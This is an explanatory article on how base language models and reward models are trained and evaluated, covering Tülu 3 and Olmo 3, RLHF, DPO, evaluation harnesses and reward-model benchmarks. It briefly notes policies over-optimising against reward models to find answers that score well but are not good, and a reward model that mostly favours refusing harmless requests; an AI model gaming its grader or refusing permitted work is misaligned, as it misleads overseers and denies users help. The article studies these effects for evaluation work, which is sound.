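# How reward models and base language models are evaluated with shared benchmarks and harnesses

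## Base models, reward models and the tools that score them

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers turn such networks into chat assistants in several stages of training, and after nearly every stage they run the result on shared test sets to see whether it improved. They test both base models, which are language models that have so far learned only to predict text, and reward models, which score or rank answers to a prompt. Developers use a reward model to train another language model or to choose among that model's answers.

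### One model, stage by stage

Tülu 3 8B is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, published its data, code and intermediate versions in November 2024. Newer models perform much better, but the order of the training stages has hardly changed.

Llama 3.1 8B is a base model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Meta produced it by pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues text. Given only a question, it may answer or add more questions in the same style, because documents on the web do both.

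The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts with good responses. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained twice over a set of 939,344 prompts. People wrote some of the responses, and stronger models such as GPT-4o generated many of them.

The next stage was preference training, in which the preferences came mostly from GPT-4o rather than from people. For most prompts, the team drew answers from four different models and had GPT-4o rate each one from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team labeled the answer with the highest mean rating "chosen" and a random lower-rated answer "rejected". The 8B model trained on 271,409 of these preference pairs.

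Last came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The team used about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check, such as the final number in a maths problem or a demand for exactly three paragraphs. A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and a wrong one earned 0. Lambert and colleagues scored the model after each stage:

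| Stage | Training data | Average of 12 benchmarks | GSM8K (school maths) | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction tuning | 939,344 prompts with responses | 60.6 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| Preference training | 271,409 preference pairs | 64.7 | 84.3 | 87.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 30,000 checkable prompts | 65.1 | 87.6 | 85.5 |

The average rises at both steps while the safety score loses 7.6 points, so the mean hides a trade.

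*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Ai2 model whose pretraining continues with 100 billion tokens of selected text ("midtraining"), into which the team deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning. The result still counts as a base model because it has only been trained to predict text, but some of that text looked like a chat. Two base models can probably differ on a question-answering test partly because one has seen more questions and answers in that layout.

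### Where the reward model comes in

In the classic recipe, which OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, the preference pairs train a reward model, whose scores then train the chat model. The chat model in this role is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when the feedback comes from a model such as GPT-4o.

Lambert and colleagues trained a reward model from their instruction-tuned model, using the same preference pairs, but gave it a smaller role. In a trial, a policy trained on reward-model scores performed slightly worse than one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model). It also took about 28 hours to train on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO, so they used DPO for the preference stage. In the last stage, a program graded the outputs, and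 the reward model only supplied starting weights for an auxiliary network. Adding the reward model's scores to the program's made the results noisier.

Reward models are still useful because a program can check a sum or a word count, but not whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used automatic checks for maths, code and exact instructions. For general chat, they had another language model, Qwen3 32B, rate each answer between 0 and 1. That judge is also a reward model, but it is built differently from the one in Tülu 3.

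Tülu 3 uses a scalar reward model, which outputs one number for each answer. It is a language model whose last part has been replaced with a small layer called a "linear head". The network converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, and the linear head computes a weighted sum of that list as the score. A generative reward model keeps the ability to write, so it produces a judgement, often with reasons, and then a verdict or a rating. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an intermediate form, in which the developer asks a language model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score.

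Scalar reward models take little compute to run because they need only one pass over the text. But they give a score without explaining it, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists first among their limitations. The two kinds of reward model serve the same purpose, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) rank both in one table in *RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models.

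### From two scores to a probability

A preference pair records which answer won and nothing about the margin. To train a scalar model on such data, developers need a rule that connects scores with wins, and nearly all of them take the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is then

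$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, the first wins with probability $e^{2} / (e^{2} + e^{1}) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$.

Training lowers the following loss, on average over all pairs:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right).$$

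The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer is the one that scored 2.0, and 1.31 if it is the other one. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 0.73. The pairs therefore don't determine where zero lies, or guarantee that a 2.0 on one prompt means the same as a 2.0 on another. The probability is also ambiguous, since 0.73 could mean that 73% of people firmly prefer the first answer, or that a single wavering judge would pick it 73% of the time. A model with one score per answer cannot distinguish these cases, which matters when the right answer depends on who is asking.

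### Best-of-N, RLHF and DPO

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Sampling doesn't change the policy's parameters, so the reward model can only pick from answers the policy can already generate. Each reply also requires generating N times as much text.

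RLHF changes the policy itself. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is than it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An answer that is now 20 times as probable contributes $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the final 8B run of Tülu 3, this subtracts 0.15, a fairly weak penalty compared with the reward of 10 for a correct answer in that run.

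The penalty on drift from the starting model exists because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for good judgement, and optimising hard enough against it tends to find answers that score well but are not good. Lambert and colleagues found that more drift typically went with lower average benchmark scores, even when a program did the grading. A year later, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty, as had become common, and reported neither over-optimisation nor instability. This may be partly because about four fifths of their prompts for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 came from maths, code and exact instructions, where cheating the grader is harder.

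Several algorithms can do this kind of training, and they differ mainly in how they determine whether a reward is better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and limits how far the policy can usefully move in one update. In Tülu 3, the value model took its starting weights from the reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) use no value model and instead compare several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, but Ettinger and colleagues removed this step. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other answers. With four answers and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the good answer gets +0.75 under GRPO without the division and +1 under RLOO. If all four rewards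 are equal, every answer gets 0 under both methods, and the policy gets no reward signal from that prompt.

DPO reaches for the same objective without sampling answers or training a separate reward model. For each preference pair it maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right),$$

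where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a new score: $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. A policy trained this way thus contains an implicit reward model, and a developer can use it to rank answers. It tends to rank them worse than a reward model trained for the purpose, according to Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*.

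### Benchmarks, harnesses and leaderboards

A benchmark is a set of items together with a metric. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and its metric is the share of correct answers. An evaluation harness is software that runs benchmarks on models. It fixes the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it and the rule for extracting an answer from the output. The best-known harness is lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their scores.

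A model's MMLU score can depend on how the benchmark is run as well as on its items, so the common habit of speaking of "the MMLU score" is risky. The Tülu 3 paper gives the instruction-tuned 8B model an average of 60.6 in one table and 60.1 in another. Ten of the twelve scores match to the decimal, but MMLU is 65.9 in the first table and 62.1 in the second, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, is 69.7 and 67.9. Because the other ten scores match, a change in how the team ran those two benchmarks is a likelier cause than a change in the model.

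"Harness" is now also a common term for the loop of prompts, tools and memory around an agent's model, an agent being a system in which a language model works through a task with tools. This kind of harness can change a score far more than evaluation software can. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, cites one environment of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. Base models and reward models are mostly tested on single prompts, and for them "harness" means the evaluation software.

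A base model is scored on what it predicts or writes. The harness either reads the probabilities the model assigns to a given text or has the model write an answer and checks it. Reward models are instead scored on how they rank answers written by others, which the makers of the test set collected beforehand, mostly from other language models, and labelled to mark the good ones. The usual metric is ranking accuracy, the share of items on which the reward model scores the chosen answer above every rejected one.

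Reward-model benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, but in RLHF the answers come from a policy that keeps changing in response to the reward model's scores. A reward model can rank the fixed set well and still have to score answers unlike any in it during training. Lambert and colleagues had this gap in mind when they trained the reward model for their PPO trial only once and left it untuned. They noted that a strong result on a reward-model benchmark does not necessarily translate into a better policy after PPO.

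## How an evaluation harness scores a base model

A base model continues text, and a harness has to score the continuation. Asked for the capital of France, a model could write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "the city on the Seine", all of which are right. The best tools for recognising that these answers mean the same thing are language models, which are also the systems being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) calls this the Key Problem of evaluation. Many base-model tests avoid it by supplying a fixed list of answers, so the harness only has to compare how much probability the model assigns to each one.

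Biderman and colleagues develop lm-evaluation-harness, or lm-eval. They take no position on which benchmarks matter, but they provide a default way of running each benchmark in the harness.

### One question, from file to score

EleutherAI's *Your First Task*, a tutorial for the harness, uses the question about France with the options Berlin, Madrid, Paris and London. To run a set of such questions, a developer writes a short task file:

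```yaml
task: capitals
dataset_path: my_org/capitals
training_split: train
test_split: test
num_fewshot: 1
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: "{{choices}}"
doc_to_target: answer
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The `doc_to_text` line is the prompt template. The harness replaces the part in double braces with the question, and `\n` starts a new line. `doc_to_choice` names the list of options, and `doc_to_target` gives the position of the correct option, counting from 0, which is 2 for Paris.

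The setting `num_fewshot: 1` puts one worked example before the question, such as a question about Japan with "Tokyo" after "Answer:". A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so worked examples are the main way to show it what kind of continuation is expected. The harness takes them from a split of the data reserved for examples if there is one, otherwise from the training questions, then from the validation questions, and as a last resort from other test questions. According to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*, the defaults are no worked examples, a blank line between any that are added, and a single space between the prompt and the answer.

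The harness puts the space between the prompt and the answer at the start of the answer, so the model has to predict " Paris" rather than "Paris". Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually attach a space to the word after it, so a prompt that ended in a space would give the model a token sequence that was rare in its training data.

The model now receives four requests, one for each city. In each, the harness joins the prompt and the answer, runs the model over the whole string once, and reads the probability of every answer token given everything before it. The log-likelihood of an answer $y$ with $m$ tokens after a prompt $x$ is the sum of the logarithms:

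$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

If " Paris" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, its log-likelihood is −0.22 − 0.11 = −0.33. If the other cities get −3.2, −4.1 and −2.9, the harness picks Paris because it has the highest log-likelihood. This earns 1 point, whereas a wrong pick would earn 0.

In this example the four cities together have a probability of about 0.83. The remaining 0.17 is spread over everything else the model could have written and doesn't affect the score. A model that gave Paris a log-probability of −9 and the other cities −10 would earn the same point, although it would almost never write any of the four. The score therefore shows only whether the model ranks the right answer above the other options, not whether it would produce that answer.

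The harness then averages the points over all questions and reports a standard error with the result. For a plain average, EleutherAI's *Metrics* gives this as the standard deviation of the points divided by the square root of the number of questions. The Challenge part of ARC, a set of school science questions, has 1,172 test questions. If a model gets 38% of them right, its points have a standard deviation of 0.486, so the standard error is 0.486 / √1172, or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 2.8 percentage points either side of the score. For statistics with no such formula, the harness uses a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement, recomputes the score each time, and measures how much the results vary.

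That error bar estimates only how much the score would vary with another sample of similar questions. It leaves out the effects of rewording the prompt or implementing the same benchmark differently, which can change a score much more.

### Whole texts and free answers

Multiple-choice questions use the log-likelihood request described above. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* lists the harness's two other request types as `loglikelihood_rolling` and `generate_until`.

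In a rolling log-likelihood request, the harness gives the model a document with no question and adds up the log-probabilities of all its tokens, which measures how well the model predicts that text. The harness splits any document longer than the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. With a window of 2,048 tokens, it scores a 4,500-token document in pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 404. The first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because the model has so little text before them. A longer window means fewer pieces, which improves a model's score somewhat regardless of how well it predicts text with the context in view. Overlapping windows reduce this problem, but moving a 2,048-token window forward 512 tokens at a time takes about four times as much computation as the non-overlapping windows that Biderman and colleagues chose.

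In a generation request, the model writes freely until it produces a stop string, such as a blank line. The harness uses these requests for arithmetic problems and code, where nobody can list the possible answers beforehand, so the Key Problem arises again. Usually, a filter extracts the answer with a search pattern, and the harness checks whether it exactly matches the reference. EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* shows a pattern that looks for "The answer is" followed by digits. It extracts 18 from "The answer is 18", but it finds nothing in "The answer is $18" and takes only the 1 from "The answer is 1,200", so a model can lose points for a correct answer. Worked examples reduce these losses by showing the model the expected format. A task file can also apply a strict and a lenient filter to the same output to show how much of a low score comes from formatting.

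For code, the harness can run the program against tests. It can also draw several answers per problem and estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. If $c$ of $n$ sampled programs pass, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 3 passes in 10 samples, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 0.92. A code score without its $k$ therefore means little.

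The request types an evaluator can use depend on their access to the model. The compatibility table in EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) lists generation as the only request type for the chat interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic, because they don't return the log-probabilities that the other types need. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can use all the request types. This is one reason log-likelihood tests are mostly used on open models and on developers' own unfinished models.

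### Long answers and short ones

Every token's log-probability is zero or negative, so a longer answer usually has a lower log-likelihood simply because it has more tokens. Take two answers to the same question:

| Answer | Log-likelihood | Length | Log-likelihood per byte | Bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −6.0 | 12 bytes | −0.50 | 0.72 |
| B | −5.0 | 5 bytes | −1.00 | 1.44 |

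The raw rule picks B because its log-likelihood of −5.0 is higher than A's −6.0. Dividing by length in bytes reverses the choice, since A then scores −0.50 and B scores −1.00. If A is correct, the model gets the question right only under the length-normalized rule, even though its probabilities are the same in both cases.

When OpenAI evaluated GPT-3, it measured answer length in tokens for many tasks. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* rejects this unit because two models that assign the same log-likelihood to every string can still get different scores per token if their tokenizers split the strings differently. For example, if answer A has a log-likelihood of −6.0, its score is −2.0 per token when a tokenizer splits it into three tokens and −1.5 when a tokenizer splits it into four. Measuring length in bytes avoids this problem because the number of bytes in an answer is the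 same for every model.

The harness reports the raw version as `acc` and the length-normalised version as `acc_norm`. Biderman and colleagues describe `acc_norm` as dividing by bytes, but the code in EleutherAI's current documentation divides by characters and offers `acc_bytes` separately. The two methods nearly always give the same score on plain English text. In Chinese, where a character usually takes three bytes, the scores can differ when the options mix Chinese with Latin letters or digits.

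Dividing by length can also overcorrect. In "the United States of America", the last word is almost certain once the model has read the others, so it adds bytes while barely lowering the total log-likelihood, which raises the average. A long wrong answer with a predictable ending can benefit in the same way. Another correction subtracts the log-likelihood that the answer has without the question, for example after only the word "Answer:". Suppose A has −9.0 there and B has −5.5. The question then raises A's log-likelihood by 3.0 and B's by only 0.5, so A wins. This correction needs extra runs of the model, and Biderman and colleagues call it nonstandard, though the harness offers it as `acc_mutual_info`.

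None of these rules is right for every benchmark, because answer length matters a great deal when the answers are whole sentences but hardly at all when they are yes or no. Anyone who publishes an accuracy should state which rule produced it.

### Bits per byte

The last column of the table above uses a different unit for the same quantity. Bits per byte is the number of bits a model needs, on average, to encode one byte of a text, and lower is better. For a text $y$ of $B$ bytes,

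$$\text{BPB}(y) = -\frac{\log P(y)}{B \, \log 2},$$

where the logarithms are natural and dividing by $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ converts the result to bits. For answer A this gives 6.0 / (12 × 0.693) = 0.72. For a whole corpus, the harness adds up the log-likelihoods of all documents and divides by the total number of bytes, so that long documents count for more.

Older papers more often report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. But perplexity depends on the tokenizer. A model with a perplexity of 8 and tokens that average 4 bytes needs 3 bits per token, or 0.75 bits per byte. A model with a perplexity of 4.76 and tokens that average 3 bytes needs 2.25 bits per token, which is also 0.75 bits per byte despite its much lower perplexity.

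Developers also compute bits per byte on the correct answer to a benchmark question, because accuracy can miss small improvements in small models. Suppose A is the correct answer and further training raises its log-likelihood from −6.0 to −5.5, while B stays at −5.0. B still scores higher than A, so raw accuracy on this question is 0 before and after. Bits per byte on A falls from 0.72 to 0.66, which shows the improvement.

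This measure ignores the wrong answers. A model that learns to write in the style of exam answers may assign a higher probability to all four options, which lowers its bits per byte even though it is no better at telling them apart. The harness also provides the Brier score, which accounts for the wrong answers. It converts the log-likelihoods of the options into probabilities that add up to 1, then sums their squared differences from a perfect prediction. If A and B are the only options, the improvement above lowers the score from 1.07 to 0.78, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

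### Answer text or answer letter

So far the model has seen only the question, and the harness has compared the text of each answer. EleutherAI calls this the cloze format. A human taking an exam would see the options too and reply with a letter. The harness can imitate this by listing them in the prompt, as in this question about Japan:

```text
Question: Which city is Japan's capital?
A. Kyoto
B. Osaka
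C. Tokyo
D. Nagoya
Answer:
```

The harness then compares the log-likelihoods of the four letters, as in the original MMLU. This format takes less compute, because each letter is normally a single token and one run of the model gives the probabilities of all four. It also removes the length problem.

Biderman and colleagues ran five base models on ARC-Challenge in both formats, without worked examples:

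| Model | Answer text (%) | Answer letter (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

With letters, GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B score close to the 25% expected from guessing, but their scores on the answer text show that they have learned some science. The gap is larger on the easier half of ARC, where GPT-NeoX-20B scores 72.4% with text and 26.5% with letters. Biderman and colleagues read its output and found that it wasn't following the format. To answer with a letter, a model has to pick an option and then connect it with the letter in front of it, and weaker base models often can't do the second step.

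Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B can answer by letter, and for them this format is probably the better measure of knowledge. It lets them compare the options before answering, which some questions require ("Which of these is the best explanation?"). Cloze scoring also lowers the score of a correct answer that is oddly worded, because an unusual phrase is improbable even when it is true. The format greatly affects how similar two models look. The gap between Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B is 6.6 points with cloze scoring and 29.6 with letters.

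These models date from 2022 and 2023. In newer models, the size at which the switch happens will depend on the training data. A base model trained on many exam questions during midtraining, as Olmo 3 was, may well be able to answer by letter at a smaller size than its predecessors.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for comparing weak and strong base models in one table. It runs each multiple-choice benchmark in both the letter and cloze formats and keeps the higher score. It also fixes the rule for length normalisation and five hand-picked worked examples for each benchmark. Keeping the higher score seems a sensible compromise, because it avoids chance scores of 25% for weak models and cloze scores that understate what strong models can do. However, if a model learns the letter format halfway through training, its score can jump at that point without a comparable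 jump in knowledge.

Biderman and colleagues point out that the opposite convention could easily have misled people. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, its own collection of text. If letters had been the standard format at the time, the scores would have made the Pile look worthless, and the team might have spent months looking for a nonexistent fault in the data.

### What the suites contain

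A suite is a collection of benchmarks that developers run together, and suites for base models test largely the same abilities. MMLU, which spans 57 subjects, and ARC test knowledge. Commonsense benchmarks include HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and WinoGrande, where it identifies which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Reading benchmarks such as BoolQ pair a passage with a yes/no question about it. In mathematics benchmarks, the model writes out solutions to school problems (GSM8K) or competition problems (MATH). In code benchmarks such as HumanEval, which has 164 problems, it completes short Python functions.

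An average over a suite of benchmarks combines different request types as well as different abilities. Knowledge and commonsense scores mostly come from log-likelihoods, while mathematics and code require the model to generate an answer, so random guessing scores 25% on ARC but 0% on GSM8K. The averaging method within a benchmark also matters. The official MMLU score averages over questions, and averaging over the 57 subjects instead can change it by several points, because some subjects have many more questions than others.

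For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built OlmoBaseEval, a suite that reports an average score for each group of related benchmarks: science multiple choice, other multiple choice, question answering, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. Small trial models solve almost none of the harder mathematics and code problems, so for these models the team measured bits per byte on the correct answers instead. For each benchmark, the team also compared how clearly it separates models with how much its score fluctuates during training.

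Benchmarks also stop separating models when scores get close to the maximum. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, replaced all six benchmarks on its Open LLM Leaderboard in June 2024, explaining that models were reaching human-level scores on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. The replaced benchmarks included GSM8K, on which the final 8B version of Tülu 3 scored 87.6 a few months later. Small benchmarks reach this point sooner. At a score of 95% on HumanEval, the standard error is 1.7 points, or about three problems, so the benchmark can't reliably rank two models that score 94% and 96%. The same benchmarks can still help developers compare small base models, or versions saved early in training.

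### The harness in 2026

EleutherAI released version 0.4.12 of the harness on 11 May 2026. The harness covers more than 60 standard benchmarks, with hundreds of subtasks and variants. The new version supports more ways of running large models, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Megatron-LM (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, release notes in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*). It also adds tests such as InfiniteBench, which uses texts longer than 100,000 tokens, and CRUXEval, which asks models to predict the inputs or outputs of Python code. Since version 0.4.10, a basic installation no longer includes the libraries that run models (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, release notes for version 0.4.10).

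Version 0.4.12 of the harness fixed errors in several benchmarks. The template for RACE, a reading test, had been dropping the body of the question. The code that prepared GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had been deleting text in brackets, which corrupted some of the answers. In MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the harness had put the answers to the worked examples in the user's part of the conversation whenever it applied a chat template. Each benchmark could still return a normal-looking score. Task files therefore carry a version number, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which release of the harness produced it.

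Version 0.4.12 also does not allow log-likelihood tasks to be combined with "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A log-likelihood request measures how likely the answer is immediately after the prompt, so the model cannot reason first. Earlier versions accepted the combination, but according to Sutawika and colleagues it failed silently.

EleutherAI settles most questions of wording by precedent. If the people who train language models agree on a procedure, EleutherAI uses it in the harness. Otherwise it falls back on, in order, the benchmark's official code, a procedure that evaluators agree on, and the team's own preference among the common versions. Biderman and colleagues say they put the trainers first because trainers are harder to influence, and because many don't release their models, so others have to copy their set-up to get comparable numbers.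 The rule makes comparison easier, but it also gives developers a large say in how their own models are tested.

Two other harnesses, HELM, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and OpenCompass, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, prescribe particular benchmarks. CRFM documents two basic methods for HELM, checking generated text for an exact match and sending a separate request for each reference answer. OpenCompass similarly either has the model generate an answer or picks the option whose text has the lowest perplexity. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* lists metrics close to EleutherAI's, plus others such as mean reciprocal rank, which gives half a point when the model ranks the right answer second.

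Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, differs from the other harnesses. It supports perplexity, but it also has scorers that use another model to grade an open answer and scorers that examine a sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent has been working. Its text matching is also more lenient. The numeric option in *inspect_ai.scorer* removes currency signs and thousands separators before it compares numbers, so "$1,200" counts as 1200.

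| Harness | Purpose | Scoring method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Run any benchmark on any model, with a default set-up for each | Log-likelihood of answers or whole texts; pattern matching on generated text |
| HELM | Compare models on a prescribed set of benchmarks | Exact match on generated text; one request per reference answer |
| Lighteval | Run benchmarks with a choice of ready-made metrics | Log-likelihood of answers, including their rank; perplexity and bits per byte |
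| OpenCompass | Compare models on a prescribed set of benchmarks | Generated answers; lowest perplexity among the options |
| Inspect | Test chat models and agents | Text and number matching; grading by another model; sandbox checks; perplexity |

The practical choices for a base model are usually the four harnesses that can compare given answers without having the model generate text. Inspect suits systems that already follow instructions, because most of its scorers examine a reply or a finished piece of work.

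## How reward-model test sets are built and scored

Much of the difficulty in evaluating a base model is getting an answer out of it and reading that answer correctly. A reward model is easier to run because it only has to score existing answers. The hard part is collecting those answers and establishing which is best.

Developers like these tests because they take little compute. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to run RewardBench 2 on a typical reward model with eight billion parameters, while each of their reinforcement-learning runs with a reward model took two days on 16 processors.

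What a test set measures depends mostly on its wrong answers. If they come from a much weaker language model, a reward model can pass by giving fluent prose higher scores, but if they differ from the right answer in only one fact, its scores have to depend on that fact.

### RewardBench and RM-Bench

Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models in March 2024. The set has 2,985 preference pairs, and a reward model earns a point whenever it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so guessing gives 50%. The accompanying paper, *RewardBench*, describes the differences between the answers as subtle but verifiable, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. This is truer of some areas than of others:

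| Area | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or rated 9 or 10 out of 10 | From a weaker model, or rated 1 to 5 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly an answer that follows the instruction | Mostly an off-topic or unhelpful answer |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request (490 pairs) or help with a harmless one (250) | The reverse |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Human solution to a maths problem, or working code | A model's wrong solution, or code with a bug |

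In Chat, length alone is often enough to identify the chosen answer. In its easiest subset, the prompt and chosen answer together average 2,283 characters, while the prompt and rejected answer average 646. For dangerous requests, where the chosen answer is a refusal, the prompt and refusal average 597 characters, while the prompt and harmful answer average 1,828. A reward model that favoured long answers would therefore do well on Chat's easiest subset and badly on dangerous requests, which partly prevents the test set from rewarding a preference for length.

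Similarly, each kind of Safety pair is a check on the other. Ai2's instructions for the software, reproduced by the open-source directory ecosyste.ms, give example scores for a model called beaver-7b-v1.0-cost. It scores 100% on offensive requests that call for a refusal, but 28.4% on harmless requests that call for help. The model mostly favours refusals, yet its Safety score, weighted by the number of pairs, is a moderate 72%.

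The overall score averages the four areas and a fifth group of older preference sets, which has half the weight of each area because the sets' training data was publicly available. Within Reasoning, Ai2 gives maths and code equal weight, although there are 447 maths pairs and 984 code pairs.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* entry now marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Ai2 has frozen the leaderboard and warns that many of the top models trained on contaminated data (test items or close copies of them). The first RewardBench is therefore mainly of historical interest, though other teams still reuse its prompts.

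RM-Bench is one of the sets that reuse them. It pairs correct answers with answers that contain subtle errors, and varies the style of both. Suppose there is a terse and an elaborate version of each answer. This gives four pairs for one prompt:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | What style suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terse | Terse | Nothing |
| Elaborate | Elaborate | Nothing |
| Elaborate | Terse | The correct answer, if the reward model likes elaborate text |
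| Terse | Elaborate | The wrong answer, if the reward model likes elaborate text |

A reward model that gets the third pair right and the fourth wrong is probably responding to presentation. A single accuracy over all four pairs would hide this, so results need to be separated by style. Two other sets apply the same idea to different features: reWordBench adds typos and paraphrases to RewardBench items, and M-RewardBench tests those items in many languages.

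### Natural errors and human votes

The wrong answers in these sets were often made on purpose, for example by inserting a bug. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that such errors may not look like those a policy makes during training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), consists of a correctness set and a human-preference set.

For the correctness set, the team took prompts from five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (Python code) and IFEval (exact instructions). Four language models each answered up to 500 prompts per benchmark, 32 times per prompt, and the benchmark's own checker automatically marked every answer right or wrong. The team then dropped prompts on which the 32 answers were all right or all wrong, and most of those where fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right.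 This left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers.

All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising answers from a stronger model. The errors in the answers are ones the language model made without being instructed to.

Frick and colleagues use several measures, the simplest of which is ranking accuracy on five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer. They also plot a best-of-K curve, which shows how often the answer the reward model scores highest among K answers is correct, for K from 1 to 32. If a quarter of a language model's answers are correct, the curve starts at 25%. With a perfect reward model, it would reach 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% at K = 4 and nearly 100% at K = 32. A poor reward model's curve may rise and then fall, because a larger K also makes it more likely that one of the answers is wrong but gets a high score.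 The team therefore reports the curve's highest point, its value at K = 32, and the gap from a perfect choice.

Natural errors were hard to detect. The best reward model in the 2024 comparison, Athene-RM-70B, had a mean pairwise accuracy of 69%, where guessing gives 50%. On MBPP-Plus, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 49% and internLM2-7B-Reward 44%. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably picks the longer answer, scored 31% on that benchmark. If it does pick the longer answer, the wrong program was usually the longer one, and a bias toward longer answers could explain how a trained reward model scores below chance.

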